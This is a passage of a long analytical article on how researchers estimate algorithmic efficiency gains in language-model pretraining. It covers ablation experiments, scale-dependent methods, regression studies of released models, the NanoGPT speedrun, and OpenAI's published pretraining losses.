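| Rescaling values before each layer | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. For that comparison, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

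Their explanation is that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern network does more damage than that part did in its original network. The size of the shortfall is less certain than the explanation. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. This is a second reason that multiplying together a decade of reported gains would overstate progress.

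For changes they couldn't easily test, the researchers took estimates from other studies: a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. An earlier statistical study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023.

### A gap that widens with scale

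To look for the missing factor of 290, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a lower loss. They fitted a curve to the best runs of each kind, with an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9:

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

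To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's computation has to grow as C^1.39, where C is the Transformer's computation and the exponent is 0.093/0.067. The gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the Transformer.

The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the smaller changes made since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of computation at every size tested.

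The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the reducible loss from 0.53 to 0.43. A Chinchilla-style run could reach the same loss as the Kaplan-style one with 3.7 times less computation.

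Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the size of a leading run in 2023, and get a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

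The largest Transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token. The extrapolation extends to 65,000 times that compute, and the result is very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held only the coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

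The 88 percent share is much more robust than the total. Even if the total were 17, with a scale-independent gain of 2.6, scale-dependent changes would account for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives a total of 6,930, twice the newer figure, but a similar share, "close to 90%". Omissions affect the share more, since adding their own estimates for datasets and tokenizers as scale-independent gains would reduce it to about 74 percent.

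The LSTM baseline may also have been weak. It had one layer, and its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, although the passages were 128 tokens long. Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer version, which was worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The factor of 352 also compares a real model with a hypothetical LSTM, since nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP in 2023.

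Progress can even disappear when the baseline changes. For example, by the paper's estimates, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way, gains 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter objected that the experiments covered six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with an efficiency gain of about 2x. One of the paper's researchers replied that these fall outside the period they set out to explain, which ended in 2023. That is fair, but it means the 88 percent figure applies better to the move to Transformers than to recent work at laboratories that already use them.

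Small experiments are also biased in what they include, because the methods that need the most engineering are the least likely to get a controlled test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes another small-scale study that left out a full mixture of experts because its designers couldn't feasibly build and test one. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's estimates for the same reason.

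### Methods that pay off only at scale

If much of the gain from a method appears only in large runs, organisations with small budgets get less from the same published ideas. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived for the Chinchilla correction gives:

| Training computation | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 18 |

A laboratory working at 10²⁴ FLOP would have wasted more than nine tenths of its computation by missing the correction, but a university group working at 10²⁰ FLOP could reasonably have ignored it or not noticed that it was needed.

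Mixtures of experts may belong in the same category. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary Transformers grows with scale. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Other methods may lose value as runs get larger. The same article cites research in which filtering the training data helps small models, but not filtering at all is best with enough computation.

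This gives the engineering case some support that FLOP counts normally don't show. When a team makes a tenfold larger run possible, it gets ten times the computation and also benefits more from every method that works better at scale. Measured against an LSTM, this additional benefit is the factor of 2.4. A historian would probably record it as algorithmic progress, but it depended on the chips as well as the invention of the Transformer.

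### Davidson's reply: measure more often

Scale dependence matters for forecasts of whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve algorithms without needing more chips. A common forecasting method divides the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If past efficiency gains were larger because training runs were growing, this method overstates what research could achieve with a fixed number of chips. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether such an explosion would happen.

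Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is small in the figures AI companies use internally. Davidson illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and, using better methods, trains another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The usual calculation goes like this:

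1. Take the performance of the 2026 model.
2. Use the scaling curve for the 2025 methods to find how much computation they would have needed to match it, say 10²⁶ FLOP.
3. Divide by what the 2026 model used. The gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

Part of this gain comes from using the new methods at three times the scale. To remove that part, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model, the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5.

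Measuring more often shrinks the bias because computation has less time to grow between models. In the example, the annual measurement is too high by a factor of 1.33. Suppose the company measures every quarter, computation grows by a factor of about 1.32 each time, and each quarter's methods contribute a fourth of the scale dependence. Each measurement is then too high by a factor of 1.33^(1/16), or 1.018. Over the year, the four errors multiply to 1.075.

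This answers a different question from Gundlach and colleagues' question. A company that compares each model with its predecessor avoids most of the distortion from an LSTM baseline, but a historian measuring progress since 2012 does not. Davidson's conclusion also depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he guessed correctly.

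### Old and new designs on old and new data

Patel and Han later addressed the debate over data with an experiment, reported in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

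Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7. Patel and Han conclude that the two are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. However, they report a joint compute-equivalent gain of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain, as it does for the components of a Transformer.

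How much the training data matters depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions resemble ordinary English web pages.

Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, because it prevented instability and saved memory and time. They include FlashAttention and other systems work in that contribution, so they don't regard the small model gain as proof that model research mattered little. The training reports make their view plausible, but an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't test it, because hardly any of the problems these methods solve arise at that size.

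### The NanoGPT speedrun

All these experiments exclude faster code by design, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, counts it because the score is time. Contestants must train a neural network to a loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a web dataset, using eight H100 chips (Jordan, *modded-nanogpt*). The target loss comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

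METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI model to help classify the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. METR sorted the records by the source of the main idea:

| Source of idea | Speedup | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 | 55% |
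| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 | 14% |

METR also graded how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes sped up training by a factor of about 21, while deep ideas and breakthroughs added a further factor of only about 1.5. One record gained 30 percent, mostly by switching to the newly released FlexAttention, and another came from upgrading PyTorch.

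There are two reasons to be careful about treating this as evidence that competent execution beats originality. The first 20 records mostly caught up with published research, so other people had already done the deep thinking. The grades also don't measure how important a record was elsewhere. For example, the Muon optimizer began as the third record, and Moonshot and DeepSeek later used it for models thousands of times larger.

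The list of records also omits failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that tried a couple of dozen changes and set a record of 81.2 seconds with one of them. Several ideas failed for engineering reasons. Training on shorter passages first should have saved about three seconds, but each change of length made PyTorch recompile the program, which took longer than the time saved. The successful change added about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds. The previous record's code took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with the same eight chips, instead of about 81.8, a difference nearly seven times as large as the improvement.

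For one of the four records credited partly to AI agents, the agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months.

### Faster code or less arithmetic?

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), asked how much of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic and how much from doing it faster. The records list times but not FLOP, so Gundlach had two AI models, Claude and Codex, estimate the FLOP for each entry. The estimates fell by almost the same factor as the times. Everything other than the reduction in FLOP, including better utilization and lower precision, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

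A rough check supports this. According to Jordan, the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion by the time the record reached 2 minutes 20 seconds. That is 13.7 times fewer tokens in 19.3 times less time, so the time per token fell by a factor of 1.4. Some of that came from doing less arithmetic per token. Faster code can't have contributed much more than a factor of 1.4.

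Systems engineering had limited room to speed up this training run. Training 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight H100s could theoretically perform 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 45 minutes the starting program took, so its utilization was already about 34 percent. Even perfect code would have been only three times as fast at the same precision. Gundlach similarly notes that the starting program already included FlashAttention and other optimizations.

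To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the original GPT-2 run of 2019, which cost up to $50,000, with a 2024 replication that cost $672. After accounting for cheaper hardware and a roughly threefold reduction in FLOP, he attributed the remaining factor of 2.25 to better software. The hardware adjustment looks wrong, though. He used a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for an H100, which is twice its usual 16-bit speed and applies to 8-bit arithmetic or specially arranged matrices. With the usual speed, hardware price-performance improved by about 5.5 times instead of 11, and the software factor doubles to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that his inputs could be off by a factor of four, so both software estimates are uncertain.

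METR cites a far higher estimate by Parker Whitfill, in which GPT-2 training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware. Whitfill's rate for savings in FLOP is similar to Gundlach's, about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which would compound to between 27 and 41 times over seven years. That leaves a factor of roughly 20 for faster processing, including the move to 16-bit arithmetic. Gundlach's method probably counts that move as better hardware, because his figure for the 2019 chips is already their 16-bit speed. As with the hypothetical laboratory whose new chips needed new software, the answer depends on whether gains from a chip feature that programmers have to learn to use count as hardware or software progress.

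Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress, at fixed data and model size, is 1.6-fold a year. This rate spreads a gain of about 30-fold over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026, although contestants achieved it in about two years, which would be more than fivefold a year. METR found that early records mostly came from applying published ideas, which supports using the longer period. But Gundlach's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the experiments he ran with colleagues gave 2.85-fold. Gundlach suggests that contestants have tuned their methods to this one task, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

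### Why one machine can't stand in for a cluster

The speedrun is a fair test of how well programmers can use a single server, but it leaves out nearly everything that made pretraining difficult in the reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training state takes about 2 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one chip. No data crosses the slower network between servers. At the per-chip failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, eight chips would be interrupted about once every 265 days, while a record run lasts less than a minute and a half.

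A measure of utilization over time wouldn't reveal the missing work either. The commenter who criticised Gundlach and colleagues collected these figures:

| Training run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

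The commenter used them to argue that systems work had improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares the work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. Engineers kept utilization roughly level while chips became faster and clusters grew by a factor of thousands. To an outsider, that looks like no algorithmic progress and a lot more computation. Byrnes also argues that such work has a ceiling, because utilization can't exceed 100 percent. This ceiling limits the gains on a given cluster, but not the size of the clusters that engineers can make usable. Gundlach likewise calls much of this work "enabling" rather than directly cost-reducing.

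A direct test would fix the model, data and method, then have teams compete to train the model on thousands of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an 81-second speedrun attempt on eight chips costs about 36 cents. An hour on 16,384 chips would cost about $33,000, and contestants would need many attempts, since most ideas fail.

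## Statistical comparisons of released models

Nobody outside the industry can afford repeated training runs on thousands of chips, but companies have trained hundreds of models of very different sizes. Researchers collect these models' test scores, release dates, developers and estimated training computation, then use regression to estimate how much the last three contribute to the scores.

### How a regression separates the causes

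A simple version of the formula is

score = a + k × log₁₀(computation) + date effect + developer effect + residual

Suppose a company releases two models in the same month, and the second used ten times as much computation and scores 0.8 higher. This suggests that k is 0.8. If a rival's model from that month used as much computation as the first model but scores 0.4 higher than it, the rival has a developer effect of 0.4. Comparing models of equal computation from the same company in different years gives the date effect. Real models rarely form such pairs, so software finds the values that best fit all the models at once. The residual is the part of a model's score that the other terms don't explain.

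Dividing an effect by k expresses it in orders of magnitude of computation. Here 0.4/0.8 is 0.5, so the rival's advantage is equivalent to using 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much computation.

### The eight-month estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured loss on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token go further every year:

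loss = E + A/(N·e^(gt))ᵅ + B/(D·e^(ht))ᵝ

Here t is the date in years, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Computation is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the computation needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The best estimate of this halving time was 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

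The 22,000-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. That figure seems to be based on a halving time of 7.8 months, the median across the ten best-fitting versions of the formula. A halving time of 8.4 months would give about 11,000-fold over the same period, and the ends of the confidence interval would give about 230-fold and 34 million-fold. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that no two models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

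Over the same years, physical computation grew about a million-fold, which accounts for about 58 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. By a second method, scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance, and algorithms accounted for the rest.

Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention among the improvements that make training more efficient, but if it lets a company process more text, their formula counts the extra text as scaling. The formula also can't distinguish better data from better use of data. Versions in which the exponents change over time fit almost as well as the one they prefer, so these data don't establish whether methods improved equally at every scale.

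### Computation and date rise together

Newer models usually have better methods and more computation, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improved the score. Suppose computation grows exactly tenfold a year and scores rise by 1 a year. Any k and yearly date effect that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly:

| k | Date effect per year | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
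| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 32-fold |

Only models that depart from the trend can help, such as small models released late. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with the overlap between computation and date by comparing models that used the same recipe at different sizes. They combined 38 tests into one capability scale, then estimated k, the effect of computation on capability, within groups of models where only computation changed. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta with four models each, so the results depend on twelve models from one company. Estimated efficiency rose fivefold a year using the original Llama models, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The average k gave sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. An ordinary regression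 on the same scale gave twentyfold.

Developers also choose how much computation to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If companies with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If a company with better methods can lead the market without a huge training run, the regression overstates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

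Whitfill suspects the second case because the 2024 study estimated the data exponent, β, at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing the yearly effect by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. The 2.7-fold yearly gain would then shrink to about 12 percent. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

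### Looking for a "secret sauce"

The 2024 formula treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added a term to it for each major developer. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models, which work at length before answering, because they didn't know how much computation these models used during the test.

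The study corrected the scores for lucky guesses and then converted them into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers. A score of 50 percent becomes 0 and a score of 73 percent becomes about 1. The study calculated training computation as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It divided the period into three parts and estimated separate effects for ten major developers and three groups of smaller ones.

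A tenfold increase in computation raised the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing the other effects by this number gives their value in computation:

| Effect | Log-odds | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period compared with the first | 0.69 | 7.5-fold |
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 0.28 | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI compared with small developers | 0.81 | about 10-fold |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 1.41 | 60.5-fold |

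The standard error of OpenAI's effect is 0.69, so the data are consistent with OpenAI having no advantage over small developers. Anthropic's effect is about as uncertain.

Efficiency also varied within companies. After accounting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this variation probably comes from the composition of the sample. Most of the open models are versions of 211 base models, and the study often gives a version the same computation as its base, so measured computation often can't explain why two versions of the same base score differently.

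### Shapley shares

Mertens and colleagues divided the differences in scores among factors using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. It adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

Suppose that computation alone explains 40 percent of the variation in scores, company alone explains 30 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent.

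1. Add computation first. It gets 40 percent, and company adds 10.
2. Add company first. It gets 30 percent, and computation adds 20.
3. Average the two orders. Computation gets 30 percent and company gets 20.

The other 50 percent is residual. The two factors overlap by 20 points because some companies both score higher and use more computation. The method gives each factor half of the overlap. This equal split is a convention and doesn't show which factor caused the higher scores.

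Across all 809 models, computation explained 32 percent of the variation, and for the major developers alone it explained 45 percent. Mertens and colleagues also divided the major developers' models into large and small ones. The other factors had these shares across the four samples:

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Shared progress over time | 3–10% |
| Company effects | 14–34% |
| Model-specific factors (the residual) | 32–47% |

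Shared progress can have the same effect as using 7.5 times as much computation and still explain little of the variation between models, because the amount of computation they use varies so much. Models at the 95th percentile of computation used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

### Why scale also explains 80 to 90 percent

Mertens and colleagues found that scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This percentage is the part of a single top model's score that the formula attributes to computation. If every company trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, computation would explain none of the differences between models but could still account for most of each model's score.

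By this measure, computation accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. These percentages depend on the starting point that scaling is measured from. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers if the starting point is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to about 62 and 84 percent.

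The change between the two models doesn't depend on that choice. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |

GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its training compute, so the score rose by less than it would have from scaling alone. But the compute figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or token count.

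To check that such estimates didn't drive the result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best recent model in that analysis was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6ND gives that figure for 14.8 trillion tokens if N includes all 671 billion parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times less. With the corrected figure and the same k, scaling's contribution to the improvement over Llama 2 falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be why its company effect is so small.

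Better methods seem to matter more below the frontier. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro needed 50 times less computation, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally. Nvidia made that final model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining, so much of the apparent reduction comes from leaving out the computation Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

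### How fast do others catch up?

The Minitron example shows what analysts call catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match a capability an existing model already has. One can measure it by choosing a score, finding each model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitting a line to those models.

A December 2025 analysis estimated how fast the computation needed to reach a given score fell, using a dozen score levels and models from 2023 to 2025. It fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection. However, the trends at individual score levels are based on few models, and one gave a rate of 30,000-fold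 a year.

Two Alibaba models show why fast rates of improvement in training efficiency are plausible. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters outperformed a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier, though it used about a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year, but this rate excludes the extra computation the newer model uses on each answer because it reasons at length.

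Steven Byrnes objects that a single rate of progress combines different kinds of change. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he compares the eight-month halving time with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold improvement a year, and with a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models of a given quality. The three rates are similar, but the last is not about training, and Byrnes thinks it comes mostly from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. He separates improvements to the learning algorithm, methods that make long texts practical, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as reasoning, that efficiency measures don't capture well.

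Byrnes also warns against counting engineering twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers bring it back to 60. Useful computation has doubled, but an analyst who records both that doubling and a separate 1.5-fold algorithmic gain gets a threefold total. Byrnes would count the engineers' work under computation, which keeps the total correct but doesn't show their contribution separately.

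As an example of a more detailed account, Byrnes divides up the savings in nanochat, Karpathy's public training program. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Optimizations | 2.5-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |

Optimizations, the category closest to systems engineering, make up about 14 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes chose the underlying figures, which are rough guesses, so that they multiply to 600. Nanochat trains on a single server.

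Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier work. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly rate implies a million-fold gain between them, and Ho doubted that their algorithms differed enough to explain it. Ho thought that better data and methods that work better at scale explained much of the rest, but wasn't sure that they accounted for the full gain.

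The estimates remain far apart. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a government regulated training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later a developer could reach the same capability with about 10²³ FLOP at the slow rate, or 3 × 10²⁰ at the fast one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still uses the eight-month figure as one of its four estimates.

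### Where engineering hides

Like other studies that count FLOP, these regressions attribute most of the effect of better utilization to computation. The direct effect is modest. With a k of 0.79, 1.5 times the computation raises a score of 50 percent to about 53.5 percent. But the 5,000-fold growth in computation at the frontier also required software that could use far larger clusters, and the regressions count all of that growth as scale. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale, "not proprietary technology", drives frontier advances, but this doesn't follow if running a model at that scale requires proprietary technology.

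The company effects also reflect some engineering. Mertens and colleagues list "engineering excellence" as one possible cause, alongside better datasets, fine-tuning and the use of larger models as teachers. The regression can't distinguish a company that catches silent bugs from one that trains on questions resembling the test.

The company effect is also a single number for the whole period. If a company improves its software halfway through, the improvement goes into the residuals of its later models. The residuals also include the effects of bugs that spoil single runs, fine-tuning, and errors in the estimated computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares estimates of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Economists often call that residual "technology", though it includes the effects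 of everything they didn't measure.

To separate out the contribution of engineering, researchers would need data that companies rarely publish. If they knew the number of chips, their theoretical speed, the length of the run and its utilization, they could distinguish how much computing capacity a company bought from how well it used that capacity. Records of restarts and abandoned runs would show the total computation that went into a finished model. Without them, a company that succeeds on its third attempt looks as efficient as one that succeeds on its first.

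A company could get a large company effect by running more experiments, by wasting less of its experimental computation, or by having better ideas. At OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs account for a minority of the computation used for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Experiments also tend to have lower utilization than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

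Even complete records wouldn't remove the bias that Whitfill describes, because companies would still choose how much computation to use based partly on their methods. Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding an outside event that changed companies' computation without changing the quality of their methods. Export controls on chips don't fit this description, because they also led DeepSeek to redesign its training software around the H800's slower links.

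## Figures that laboratories publish about their own progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models (models that have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning) since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep these figures private. Anthropic replied with its own loss curve twelve days later. Both companies have also begun to estimate how much of their research their models carry out.

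### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI reports the loss under its other name, log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.4 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". Then

log-perplexity = −(ln 0.1 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.02)/3 = (2.30 + 0.92 + 3.91)/3 = 2.38

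Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. The perplexity here is 10.8, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a log-perplexity of 2.15 and a perplexity of 8.5.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards a model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding how AI advances. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the log-perplexities he gives, from which the other two columns follow:

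| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

These values are far lower than the one for the chocolate sentence because the test text is code, which is much more predictable. It comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. According to Lockwood's notes on an OpenAI discussion, *GPT 4.5*, the team behind that model called the codebase its best held-out test and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

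OpenAI matched abilities to losses after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for the range around 0.7 is therefore a guess based on few precedents.

### A sevenfold acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

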